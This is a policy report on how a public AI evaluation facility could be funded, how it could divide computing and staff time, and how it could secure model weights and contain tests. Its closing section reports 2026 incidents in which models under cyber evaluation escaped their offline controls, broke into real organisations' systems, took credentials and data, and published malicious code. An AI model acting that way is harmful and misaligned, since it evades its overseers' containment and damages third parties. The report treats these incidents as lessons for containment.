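**Appropriations** are the natural way to pay for work that benefits the public. They protect a facility from developers' influence but not from political decisions, as CAISSI's experience shows. A multi-year plan like Britain's helps with hiring, since a specialist is more likely to leave a company for a job that will still exist in three years. But DSIT calls its figures a guide, and may move money away from programmes that underspend or perform poorly. An evaluation facility could underspend because a developer delivered its model late, so its charter should let it carry unspent money into the next year.

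User charges make people consider whether they need a test, and they stop developers from getting private product tests at public expense. But most of the money from charges comes from organisations with large budgets, often the developers whose models the facility also has to judge. The facility may begin to favour tests that developers will buy over those they are worried about.

**A levy** collects money from developers without selling them anything. The best-known American precedent is the fee that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company pays when it submits a new drug for review. In fiscal year 2025, the fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and the company doesn't get it back if the FDA rejects the drug. Companies also pay an annual fee for drugs already approved. The agency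 uses the money to review drugs, and in return it commits to targets for how fast it reviews them.

The law lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a minimum, so legislators can't simply replace tax money with industry money. An AI levy should have the same condition. Otherwise legislators might follow a $7 million levy with a $7 million cut, leaving the facility with the same budget but more dependent on developers.

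The law also gives companies a regular say in their reviewer's priorities, a weakness that an AI levy could avoid. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the drug industry. The current version expires in September 2027. If an AI facility had to negotiate with developers in this way, the talks should cover practical matters such as response times, but not the choice of tests or the publication of findings.

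A drug company pays the FDA's review fees because it can't sell a new drug without the agency's approval, but an American developer can sell an untested AI model. A fee for each test would therefore give developers a reason to volunteer fewer models. Every developer above a public threshold should instead pay an annual levy, whether or not it submits a model that year.

Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would be fairer than charging them equally. If ten developers split a $7 million levy equally, each would pay $700,000, which might be trivial for the largest but difficult for the smallest. Under a revenue formula, a company with half the group's revenue would pay $3.5 million. Congress would still have to pass a law to impose the levy, and it has so far struggled to pass even bills that cost developers nothing.

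Philanthropic money can arrive faster than an appropriation and pay for work that neither ministers nor developers want. It is less suited to running costs, because a donor may lose interest when the facility needs to replace its chips. A donor with a large shareholding in a developer also has nearly the same conflict of interest as the developer. The facility should apply its conflict rule to donors and publish their gifts.

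**Model credits**, which are prepaid use of a developer's models, can make a budget look much larger than it is. The British government announced "up to £300mn" for its new AI Biosecurity Lab, but only £100 million of this is public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

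This arrangement may be sensible for the lab, whose first job is to use AI to detect diseases and develop treatments, but it would suit an evaluation facility less well. Credits mostly pay for tokens, which were the cheapest part of the Zero Energy test. A million dollars of credit would cover nearly 6,000 GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median cost, but it wouldn't pay anyone to build the network or read the results. The facility also couldn't spend one developer's credits on a competitor's model, so developers that gave more credits might get more tests than others, or more favourable ones.

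Credits from a developer are still worth accepting for running that developer's own models, if the facility decides who may spend them. The facility should record the credits separately from its income and keep enough cash to finish a test if the developer cancels them. It should never use them to justify a smaller appropriation.

### American charging rules

The facility's operator may not be free to set its own prices. In the United States, Circular A-25, a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), generally requires federal agencies to charge people who receive a special benefit that the general public doesn't get.

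When an agency acts as a government, for example by issuing a licence, it should charge users its full cost. When it sells or leases something as a business would, it should charge the market price, which may be more than the cost. Different rules could therefore apply to two parts of the same project. Ordinary computing has a market price because many companies rent out chips, but a classified test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons has none, so the facility would have to base its price on cost.

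Full cost under the circular includes direct spending and overheads such as management, rent and wear on equipment. The yearly charge for wear on a test environment depends on how long the facility expects it to last. If the facility expected a $1.25 million range to last five years, it would include $250,000 a year in its prices. If the range then lasted only one year, users' fees would cover too little of its cost, and taxpayers would pay the rest.

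The circular allows free services when the benefit goes mainly to the public and it is hard to identify a particular beneficiary. A published evaluation meets the first condition, but a university that uses the machines is an easily identified beneficiary. OMB can approve exceptions, but it would be safer for the facility's charter to state that approved tests in the public interest are free.

Whether a facility can keep its fees can matter more than how much it charges. Federal agencies normally have to send the money they collect to the Treasury, unless a law lets them keep it. A facility run by an agency office could sell $7 million of computing without being able to spend any of it on staff. Any law that establishes such a facility should let it keep its fees and carry them over from year to year.

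The Department of Energy has its own version of full cost recovery for proprietary users. These users reimburse the laboratory for staff who operate equipment, and may also have to pay a federal administrative charge to cover the department's own costs. National laboratories have commonly quoted a charge of 3%. At that rate, 100,000 accelerator-hours at $5 each would cost $515,000 instead of $500,000. The department also expects each laboratory to recalculate the cost of using its facility every year.

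Payments from users reduce the public's share of the running costs, as the department argues they do, only if those users fill time that the facility would have had to fund anyway. If the facility bought extra chips to attract paying users who then didn't come, the public's share would rise.

Military test ranges have a more flexible rule. Under 10 U.S.C. 2681, the Defense Department may let companies use its major ranges for commercial tests. A company must pay all the direct costs of its test, but the department decides how much of the indirect costs to charge. The payments go back to the accounts that covered the work. The department can also stop a test immediately if it certifies that the test would harm public safety, property, national security or foreign policy.

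An evaluation facility could use the same flexibility to fill empty hours. Suppose $2 of its $5 hourly cost is direct and $3 is indirect. Selling a spare hour to a small testing company for $3 would cover the direct cost and contribute $1 towards the building and management. Under full cost recovery, the company would have to pay $5 or the chips would sit idle. But an official who can grant discounts can also favour friends, so the facility should publish its discounts and offer them to every qualified user.

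The supercomputing center NERSC subsidises some companies' private research. The companies have to win time through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, a Department of Energy competition for its supercomputers. The department then covers the cost, though it may require the company to contribute part of it. Selected American companies qualify automatically, while foreign ones need express approval from the head of the department's computing program.

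The subsidy covers the normal service. Companies pay separately for extras such as additional storage or work outside normal hours, under terms agreed in advance. In return for the subsidy, the title and scope of each project are public, and NERSC and the company agree on a list of results to release.

This is a good model for helping small commercial evaluators, who might otherwise be crowded out by large developers. A company that won 20,000 accelerator-hours at half price would pay $50,000, and the public would pay the other $50,000. The company could keep its client's secrets but might have to publish its test method or overall failure rates. A facility that copied the NERSC contract should fix the wording, because one article contains the standard promise that the user will reimburse staff costs in full, and another mostly removes that promise.

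### How selling time affects public users

The effect of these rules is easier to see with an invented facility. It has 1,000 chips that are available 80% of the time, which gives 7.0 million usable accelerator-hours a year. It costs $35 million a year to run:

- $14 million for computing, including tokens for closed models
- $5 million for premises and security
- $12 million for staff
- $4 million for test environments.

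The $35 million cost would be three and a half times CAISI's present budget but only about half of the lowest estimate for running CAISI+. Dividing it by 7.0 million hours gives a full cost of $5 an hour. The example leaves out the administrative charge and assumes that the facility is allowed to keep its fees.

The facility initially plans to sell 20% of its time, or 1.4 million hours, to companies for private tests. These sales would raise $7 million, and public funds would cover the remaining $28 million. The other 5.6 million hours would go to public users, meaning government agencies and outsiders who publish their results.

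If Congress appropriates only $21 million, the facility has to earn $14 million, so it must sell 2.8 million hours, or 40% of its time. Public users' time falls to 4.2 million hours. The appropriation and the public's hours have both fallen by a quarter, so on paper the public has lost only the hours that Congress chose not to fund.

That calculation assumes the facility can find buyers for twice as many hours. Frontier developers have plenty of their own chips and would come mainly for the environments and expertise. If demand from paying users were half of what the facility expected, each plan would have a funding gap.

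| | 20% sold, as planned | 20% plan, demand halves | 40% sold, as planned | 40% plan, demand halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $28 million | $28 million | $21 million | $21 million |
| Hours sold | 1.4 million | 0.7 million | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| Income from sales | $7 million | $3.5 million | $14 million | $7 million |
| Shortfall | None | $3.5 million | None | $7 million |
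| Hours for public users | 5.6 million | 5.6 million | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| Unsold hours | None | 0.7 million | None | 1.4 million |

Leaving hours unsold saves very little, because the facility still has to pay for the chips, the building and the staff. Under the second plan, it could ask Congress for another $7 million and give the unsold 1.4 million hours to public users. Congress would then have spent $28 million for 5.6 million public hours, as in the first plan, but after several months of uncertainty.

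Raising prices wouldn't solve the problem either. If the facility spread its $35 million in costs over the 5.6 million hours still in use, the price would rise to $6.25 an hour. Even if every customer stayed, sales would bring in $8.75 million, leaving the facility $5.25 million short. To close the gap, it would have to charge $10 an hour, and customers would be paying for idle chips as well as the ones they use. Some would leave, which would push the price up again.

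The facility might therefore have to cut its spending. It can't quickly reduce its commitments on chips and premises, so most of the cuts would fall on the $16 million for staff and test environments. A $3.5 million shortfall would take 22% of that money, and a $7 million shortfall would take 44%. The facility would lose staff and test environments that set it apart from a company renting out chips, so even fewer customers would want to pay for it the following year.

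Selling no more than 20% of its time would keep this risk manageable. The facility should also hold a reserve of $3.5 million, enough to cover a year in which paying demand halves. Saving this at $700,000 a year would take five years, so a one-off grant at the start would be better. Asking customers to commit to a year's use and pay part of the fee in advance would give the facility more warning of a fall in demand.

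A single report could also halve demand if it drove away a developer that bought half the paid hours. Under the 40% plan, that developer would provide $7 million, a fifth of the budget. The director would know that publishing an unfavourable evaluation might lead to 28 specialists losing their jobs, and no rule on publication would completely remove that pressure.

The facility should therefore also limit each developer and its affiliates to 5% of total income, or $1.75 million a year in this example. That would buy 350,000 hours, enough for a lot of private testing. With this limit, the facility would need at least four customers to sell 20% of its time and eight to sell 40%. There may not be eight companies willing to pay that much, and the operator should find out before it accepts a smaller appropriation.

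## Allocating computing time and staff

Users usually want more computing time than a facility has, especially on AI chips, so the facility has to decide who uses its machines and when. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which allocates time on the country's research computers, granted applicants 84% of the ordinary computing they requested but only 31% of the graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models.

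### Six ways to divide time

Under a reserved share, each class of user gets a fixed part of the year's computing time. Everyone can plan ahead, and the host agency can't take the whole machine. However, hours may go unused in one share while users in another are waiting.

Competitive merit review gives computing time to the proposals that experts rate highest. It rewards good ideas rather than money or speed, but it takes months and tends to favour applicants who already know how to use a similar machine.

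Handling requests first come, first served needs almost no administration, and NIST does this with the models that companies submit to its testing program. It works for small requests, but for large ones, the computing time would go to whoever had staff free to apply as soon as applications opened.

A facility can ration faster service without selling time to the highest bidder, which would favour developers. The supercomputing center NERSC gives each project an allocation of node-hours (a node is one of the many computers that make up the machine) and deducts more of them for urgent jobs. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* sets the deduction for a premium job at twice the normal number of hours, rising to four times once a project has used 20% of its allocation on premium jobs.

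Users who accept interruptions are charged fewer hours. NERSC lets their jobs run for at least two hours at the normal rate. It may stop them after that, but it charges only a quarter of the normal rate for each further hour on a GPU node. A ten-hour job on one node would be charged as four hours if nothing interrupted it. NCAR, the American center for atmospheric research, charges 150% of the normal rate for premium jobs and 20% for interruptible ones. If a small university and a large agency have equal budgets of hours, running the same job sooner uses the same share of each budget.

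A lottery draws winners from the proposals that reviewers consider good enough. The British Academy has used one for small research grants. A lottery is fair when reviewers can't reliably tell these proposals apart, and it stops them from favouring famous groups. But bad luck could leave a serious risk untested, so an evaluation facility should use a lottery only to settle close cases.

Finally, a director can grant time at their discretion. This is the quickest method and suits trial runs and unexpected needs, but it lets the director reward friends, so facilities usually limit it to a small share of the year's time.

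### How public supercomputers combine them

The Department of Energy uses most of these methods to allocate time on its supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Up to 60% of the time is awarded through INCITE, a yearly competition for the largest projects (INCITE, 2024). Another 30% goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), the competition that also subsidises some companies' research at NERSC. The directors of the two computing facilities allocate the remaining 10%.

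INCITE asks outside panels to judge each proposal's scientific merit, and specialists at the facilities check whether the team is ready to use the machine. An awards committee makes the final choice and, if requests exceed supply, may cut the hours of successful projects to support more of them. INCITE also sets aside 10% of the time for researchers within ten years of their doctorates.

For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours on three machines, and it supported 75 projects (INCITE 2025). DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimates that ALCC has 37 million node-hours on the same machines in the year from July 2026. If that is ALCC's full 30% share of the machines' time, INCITE's 60% share would be about 74 million node-hours, probably about half of what applicants requested.

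ALCC offers smaller awards. In an earlier cycle, it did not consider requests for more than a quarter of the hours it had on any machine, according to DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. One of its purposes is to respond to national emergencies. DOE Office of Science (2009) gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which received time to calculate storm surges after Hurricane Katrina. ALCC accepted proposals all year in 2009, but its latest call had a single deadline in January. Anyone who needed computing time for an emergency in February would probably have to rely on a director's discretion.

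The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) allocates most of its computing time according to the priorities of its sponsor, the US Department of Energy. Managers of the department's research programs award 80% of the time, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) awards 10%, and NERSC's director controls 10%, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

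The NAIRR pilot, which pools computing from government and companies, accepts proposals at any time. At least two reviewers read each three-page proposal, and a committee matches the successful ones to machines (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*). The wait can be up to three months, which NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes to the volume of requests. In the first round in 2024, reviewers approved 50 projects but the pilot had resources for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

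| Program | Share of machine time | From application to start | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% at Argonne and Oak Ridge | About six months from the late June deadline | Merit review |
| ALCC | 10–30% at Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC | About five months from the January deadline | Merit review and department priorities |
| NERSC mission science | 80% at NERSC | About three and a half months from the October deadline | Choice by program managers |
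| Directors' time | About 10% at each | Varies, with no annual deadline | Discretion |
| NAIRR pilot, full projects | Varies by machine | Up to three months, then one to three weeks of set-up | Merit review |
| NAIRR pilot, start-up projects | Capped amount on one machine | Decision within two weeks | Short review |

The pilot's matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael and Middelkoop note that applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the other partners. An evaluation facility should make this the default, because a developer could otherwise learn months in advance that someone plans to test its models.

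The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the permanent program's operations center, but NSF's announcement doesn't set shares of computing time or deadlines for decisions.

The EU's EuroHPC program and Britain's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol, also combine several routes, with short applications for small projects and competitions for large ones. The EU's share of the time on a EuroHPC supercomputer depends on how much of the machine's cost it paid.

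### Approving tests before the model arrives

All the yearly competitions are too slow for evaluating a model that a developer lends for 30 days. If a developer offered one in July, an INCITE applicant would have just missed the deadline for the following year's computing time and would have to wait another 18 months to start. Even the NAIRR pilot's normal route could take three times as long as the loan.

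Delays do less harm in most sciences than in AI evaluation. A simulation of a fusion reactor is about as useful in March as in January, but in those two months an AI model may go on sale or become outdated. The largest supercomputer programs can spend half a year choosing the best projects because the research questions will still be worth answering.

An evaluation facility can keep merit review if it approves the test and the team before a model is available. A university group, for example, might propose a test of whether models deceive their users and win 50,000 accelerator-hours to use once a suitable model arrives. The review panel would have months to judge the method, and when a developer offered a model, staff would only have to check that the test suited it.

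The facility in the funding example has 7.0 million accelerator-hours a year. It might divide them as follows.

| Share | Hours | How to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, 40% | 2.8 million | Reserved amounts for each agency |
| Public-interest research, 30% | 2.1 million | Merit review in advance, with a lottery for close cases |
| Paying users, 20% | 1.4 million | Published prices, in order of booking |
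| Urgent reserve, 10% | 0.7 million | Decision by a named official, using published criteria |

If agencies other than the host were guaranteed 15% of the whole year's hours, as proposed in the checklist for agencies, they would get at least 1.05 million of the 2.8 million hours. The example has no separate director's share, so small trial runs should come out of the research share. If the director used the urgent reserve for ordinary projects, it might be empty when a dangerous model arrived.

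INCITE allocates all its computing time when it announces its awards and keeps no reserve, so a team that runs out must ask whether another program has any left. That makes sense for work planned a year ahead. The evaluation facility needs a reserve because its staff can't know in January which developers will offer a model in May.

### Displacing other work and paying it back

Suppose a developer lends the facility an unreleased model and its weights for 30 days. The government wants to retrain many copies to see whether hidden skills emerge. This will take 400,000 accelerator-hours, which comes to $2 million at the full cost of $5 an hour.

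The annual reserve covers the 400,000-hour test and leaves 300,000 hours. But the facility can supply only about 583,000 hours in an average month, so running the test in one month would take 69% of that month's capacity. The tenth held in reserve provides only 58,000 hours a month. The facility can't save unused chip time from January for May, so the other 342,000 hours must come from people who expected to be using the machines.

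Those people would share 183,000 hours that month instead of the usual 525,000, a cut of 65%. The facility could then give them the reserve's 58,000 hours each month, which would replace the lost time in just under six months. The number of months needed is the urgent test's hours divided by the reserve's monthly hours, minus one. The facility would finish making up for a January test in late July, but after an October test it would still have 225,000 hours to replace at the end of the year.

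The facility can avoid this debt by lending out the reserve from the start. When no urgent test is running, other users work through their own allocations faster than planned. By the end of September they could have used 5.25 million of the 6.3 million hours they are due for the year, leaving 1.05 million owed. The last three months provide 1.75 million hours. If an urgent test took 400,000 of those in October, the remaining 1.35 million would cover what users were owed and leave the same 300,000 spare.

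This works no matter when the urgent test happens, as long as urgent tests take no more than 700,000 hours in the year and other users can work early. Everyone eventually gets their full allocation, but displaced users have to wait. The delay can be serious, particularly for someone testing another borrowed model.

The following rule would limit the harm:

1. A test is urgent only if the model will leave before ordinary time becomes available and the result could change its release or help people defend against it. An official from outside the requesting agency decides within two working days.
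2. Jobs that users have marked as interruptible, in return for a lower charge, stop first. If that isn't enough, agencies, researchers and paying users give up time in proportion to their shares.
3. Tests of other borrowed models keep running, unless the official finds that the new one is clearly more important.
4. Users have a day to save their work before a job stops. If they lose results anyway, the facility also repays the hours spent producing them.
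5. Displaced projects have first claim on spare time, and their deadlines move back by the length of the interruption. A paying user can choose a refund instead.
6. Urgent work beyond the year's reserve comes out of the requesting agency's own allocation.
7. The facility publishes the hours taken and repaid each quarter, with classified tests included only in the totals.

The sixth term does the most to discourage agencies from misusing the reserve. A second test of the same size would exceed the reserve by 100,000 hours, and the agency that wanted it would have to give up other tests to free those hours. An official is less likely to call a routine purchase urgent if the agency would lose other tests as a result.

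Two such tests could not run in the same month, because they would need 800,000 hours. The facility would have to shrink one, postpone one or ask for a longer loan. If it shrinks a test, the report should give the reduced budget.

### Ranking by score or by score per hour

Merit review normally produces scores, which the facility has to turn into awards. Suppose it has 1 million research hours left and three proposals. Proposal A scores 90 points and needs all the hours. B scores 80 and C scores 70, and each needs 0.5 million.

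If the facility funds the highest score, A gets all the hours. If it ranks by score per hour, B comes first with 160 points per million hours, C second with 140 and A last with 90. The facility would fund B and C, for a total of 150 points compared with A's 90.

A facility can't compare sets of projects by adding up their review scores unless it knows what score a worthless project would get. Suppose it must choose between project A, which scored 90, and projects B and C, which scored 80 and 70. B and C have 150 points together, but reviewers may rarely score any project below 60. If a worthless project would score 60, only the points above 60 count, and the two choices tie at 30. If a worthless project would score 65, A has 25 useful points and B and C have 20 between them. The problem remains even if every reviewer agrees on all three scores.

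Adding scores is legitimate when zero means no value and each extra point is worth the same, whether it takes a project from 20 to 21 or from 89 to 90. Reviewers must also apply the same standard to every proposal. If the biology panel were strict and the hacking panel generous, hacking projects would get more hours for no good reason.

The value of each project must also not depend on which others are chosen. If B and C both test whether models cheat on the same kind of task, the second may add little. But if C repeats B's test with a different method, the two may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, because agreement between them would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

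Most review scores probably don't meet these conditions. INCITE's committee starts with the panels' rankings instead of adding up scores, then balances the number of projects against the time each needs to achieve something. An evaluation facility could also ask the panel whether it would rather have project A's results or those of B and C together. That is practical for a few finalists, but not for every combination of twenty projects.

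Cutting A's request might allow a better allocation. If A's results would still be more valuable than C's at half size, the facility should fund B and half of A. It should ask applicants in advance what they would do with half the hours they request. For many evaluations, testing fewer models would be safer than giving each model less time, because less time could make a model look weaker than it is.

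Ranking by score per hour has other problems. A proposal with 20 points that needs 0.1 million hours gets 200 points per million hours, more than B. If A were the only other proposal, funding the small project first would leave 0.9 million hours, too few for A, and the facility would get 20 points instead of 90. The method also encourages applicants to ask for too little time or to split one project into several. Comparing small requests only with other small requests would reduce both problems. The Energy Department does something similar by sending very large requests to INCITE and smaller ones to ALCC.

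### When experts run out first

For many tests of frontier models, the scarce resource will be staff time rather than computing, which was the scarce resource in the examples so far. A test of a closed model on its developer's machines may use none of the facility's chips but still need weeks of work from the facility's biologists.

Suppose six of the facility's 48 specialists are biologists who each work 44 weeks a year, or 264 weeks in total. A full biological test, including preparation and the report, takes three of them six weeks, or 18 weeks of work. They could complete 14 such tests a year if they did nothing else. Even if each test used 20,000 accelerator-hours, all 14 would take only 4% of the facility's computing time.

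Buying more chips would not let the facility run more tests if its staff had no time to run them. The facility should therefore award staff time and computing together. It should budget staff weeks separately for each specialty, since a network engineer can't assess answers about pathogens. NERSC similarly keeps separate budgets of hours for its two kinds of node, and projects can't exchange hours on one for hours on the other.

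Supercomputing centers already ration expert help to some extent. INCITE gives each project a consultant, usually with a doctorate, who supports four or five projects at once. At that rate, its 75 projects for 2026 need 15 to 19 consultants. Consultants can split their time because the researchers do most of the work, but a biologist marking a model's answers has much less time for other projects.

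In its 2026 call for AI projects, NERSC offered advice on running programs efficiently but generally not on developing models. Argonne's APEX program is more generous, giving teams computing time along with embedded staff and postdoctoral researchers, according to ALCF's *allocation programs and awards*. An evaluation facility would need to offer both kinds of support, because most users could manage with advice but a few would need specialists to join their teams.

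The NAIRR pilot asks applicants whether staff support is essential, helpful or unnecessary. The facility should ask the same question for each specialty and require an estimate in weeks. If biologists' time is the scarcest resource, reviewers should compare how much each project would achieve per week of it, instead of per accelerator-hour. This would rightly favour a university that brought its own biologists, because the facility's biologists could then help other projects.

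The reserve for urgent requests should include staff time as well. Ten percent of the biologists' time is about 26 weeks, enough for one full test with eight weeks left. Until an urgent request arrives, they can spend the reserved time on work that is easy to interrupt, such as writing new questions. But the facility should protect some question writing from interruption, because its old questions will become less useful over time.

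Staff time is harder to give back to a displaced project than machine time. A biologist who spends March on an urgent test can't work double hours in April. The facility should extend the project's deadline and tell the team when its specialist will be back. It could also keep outside experts on call who already have any clearances they need, though other agencies may want the same people during a national emergency.

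### Taking back unused hours

Some users who win time don't use it, while others run low before the year ends. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half of NERSC's projects had used less than 8% of their allocation, and more than 20% had used nothing, according to NERSC (2024). By 1 October, 23.9% of projects had used at least 90% of their initial award of GPU time, while only 39.7% were on pace to use that much by the end of the year, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*.

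NERSC takes computing time from projects that fall behind their own plans and returns it to the programs that awarded it, which can give it to other projects. This helps avoid long queues late in the year, when everyone tries to catch up. NERSC does not reduce a new project's time during its first 60 days.

ALCC will cut underused allocations twice in its current year. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10% of its allocation by 1 November 2026 loses 25% of its unused balance. A project that has used less than 25% by 1 March 2027 loses half of its unused balance.

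A project with 100,000 hours that had used 5,000 by November would lose 23,750. If it had used 15,000 in total by March, it would lose another 30,625 and have 30,625 left. The project leader gets a warning two weeks before each cut and may ask for an exemption.

Repeated cuts to a project's allocation can easily penalize it twice for the same delay. NLR, the Energy Department's laboratory in Colorado, avoids this by subtracting earlier reductions from later ones, according to its *Resource Allocation Reductions*. If a project loses 10,000 units in the first quarter and the formula calls for a total reduction of 25,000 by the second, the laboratory takes only another 15,000.

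An evaluation facility could use ALCC's schedule, with this correction, for teams studying open-weight models, because they can start whenever they like. The schedule would be unfair to a team waiting for a developer to lend it a model. That team might use nothing for eight months and then need all its hours in 30 days.

If a group is waiting for a model to test, its award period should start when the model arrives. Until then, other users can run their work early on the idle chips. If no suitable model arrives within a year, the award should lapse, but the group should be able to renew it after a short check that the test is still worth running.

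When the loan ends, the group should immediately return most of its unused hours to the facility. It could keep a tenth for rerunning disputed results, if the developer allows further access. The facility should offer the returned time first to anyone displaced by an urgent test, then to the researchers with the best proposals it had to reject. If the host agency could claim the hours instead, it would benefit whenever an outside user's model arrived late.

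## Protecting models and containing tests

A facility that tests frontier models has to keep sensitive material from leaking, including model weights, unpublished test questions, dangerous answers and classified information. It also has to prevent the system under test from affecting anyone outside the test.

A test may need strong protection against theft but little containment, or the reverse. If a team asks an unreleased model 500 multiple-choice questions about viruses, both the model and the questions are worth stealing, but a model that can only pick answers can do little harm to outsiders. If another team gives an open-weight model a hacking task, the weights are already public, but the agent needs a sealed network as much as an unreleased one would. A facility that based its containment rules on how secret a model was would be too lax with the second team.

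### Three levels of secrecy

A facility could protect secrets with three tiers. The waiting times below are assumptions for planning and apply to a new user.

| Tier | Suitable work | What a user needs | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | Open-weight models and public products | A user agreement and an account | Days |
| Closed network | Unreleased models, versions with reduced safeguards, cyber ranges | Identity and conflict checks, training in safe handling | Two to six weeks |
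| Classified rooms | Tests that draw on secret information about weapons or attackers | A security clearance and an official need to know | Many months |

The open network is for ordinary work, though users may still want to keep their questions private. Hansen reports in MeriTalk that in early 2026 NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models for its testing center. It wanted hosts that could set up newly released models quickly and would not keep data from the tests.

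Machines on the closed network have no general internet connection, and staff check every file that enters or leaves. If the model runs on its developer's machines, the network needs only one outside connection, to the developer.

Classified rooms burden users the most. Users have to work on site, leave their phones outside and let an official review their notes before taking them away, which also delays publication. Anyone who applied for a clearance on the day a model arrived would almost certainly not receive it before a 30-day loan ended.

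Most projects can keep the classified part small. For example, a cleared biologist could mark the few answers that touch on secret information, while the rest of the team worked on the closed network.

### A small cluster to withstand state attackers

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for AI systems in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The first level stops amateurs, and the third is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. The fifth, SL-5, is for an organisation that a foreign state has made a top target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this level would require of networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers. An SL-5 network has no connection to outside networks. It may link several sites through encrypted connections, but each site must meet the full standard, including the physical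 rules for classified rooms.

The Federation of American Scientists wants its proposed CAISI+ to have a modest SL-5 cluster for hosting and analysing frontier models. The center would use Energy and Defense department rooms and computers for the most highly classified work, which the Commerce Department has no authority to originate.

A small cluster is easier to defend because it has fewer machines and fewer people with access, but it is too slow for some tests. The urgent retraining test in the allocation example needed 400,000 accelerator-hours within 30 days, which would take about 700 chips. A cluster of 100 chips would need about seven months. It also couldn't test a model that stayed on the developer's machines, because it would have no connection to them.

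Thieves might steal a model from its developer rather than from the evaluation facility. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, guessed that most frontier labs were between SL-2 and SL-3, with a few starting on SL-4. Developers have been strengthening their defences. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But as long as developers' own copies are easier to steal, an SL-5 cluster protects the model less than would be expected for its price.

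The cluster would still protect what only the facility has, such as unpublished tests and several competitors' models together. It might also persuade a developer to lend weights it would otherwise withhold. A facility should probably build a cluster only after developers have agreed to supply weights if it does, and use borrowed classified rooms until then.

The technology is not available off the shelf either. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists a draft standard, a roadmap and prototypes among the planned work. The think tank IFP has proposed a national programme to reach SL-5, with research on hardware, software, staff and buildings. Suitable AI chips may not be available in time.

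### Testing a model without holding it

Model weights are safest when they stay on the developer's machines. Evaluators can already send questions to a model there, but the developer may then see the questions. The draft clause forbidding developers to train on users' questions helps, but users cannot easily check that a developer has obeyed it.

In March 2026 CAISI signed its CRADA with OpenMined, which makes software for computing on data that its owner won't share. The two organisations are studying how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private information without seeing or copying it (Executive Gov, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).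 In such systems, the researcher typically submits the analysis as code, the owner approves it and runs it on the private data, and the researcher receives only the result.

The agreement covers research and doesn't offer outsiders a service. NIST says the research might help measure, for example, effects on the workforce and productivity, which are much less sensitive than weapons. But the same approach could let a hospital or bank test a model on records it can't legally hand over.

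A pilot in August went further by hiding the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from Google, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google ran the pilot on a Gemini Flash Lite model with OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, AVERI and MLCommons.

The pilot used a secure enclave, an area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read. An enclave generally works in four steps:

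1. The hardware encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
2. It produces a signed record of exactly which software is running there.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the record, then release the keys to the encrypted weights and questions.
4. The model answers inside the enclave, and only the outputs that both sides agreed on can leave.

The fourth step requires deciding whether the answers leave the enclave along with the scores. If they do, people can read them and catch the automatic grader's mistakes, but the evaluator has to protect any dangerous answers. The partners in the pilot also had to trust Google's cloud service, so a public facility would be better off running its own enclave.

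Enclaves are less suitable for testing agents, because a developer that can't see what its model is doing can't notice if the model starts to attack a third party. The facility would need its own monitor inside the enclave. Otherwise, hiding the test from the developer would make the test harder to contain.

### How tests reached real organisations in 2026

In July 2026, some models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got past the controls that were meant to keep them offline. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

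OpenAI had earlier warnings, including in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not grasp the wider problem, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. It then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training.

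OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, either from a test environment run by Irregular or while interacting with one. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

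At one organisation, the models took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of these incidents. But Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months.

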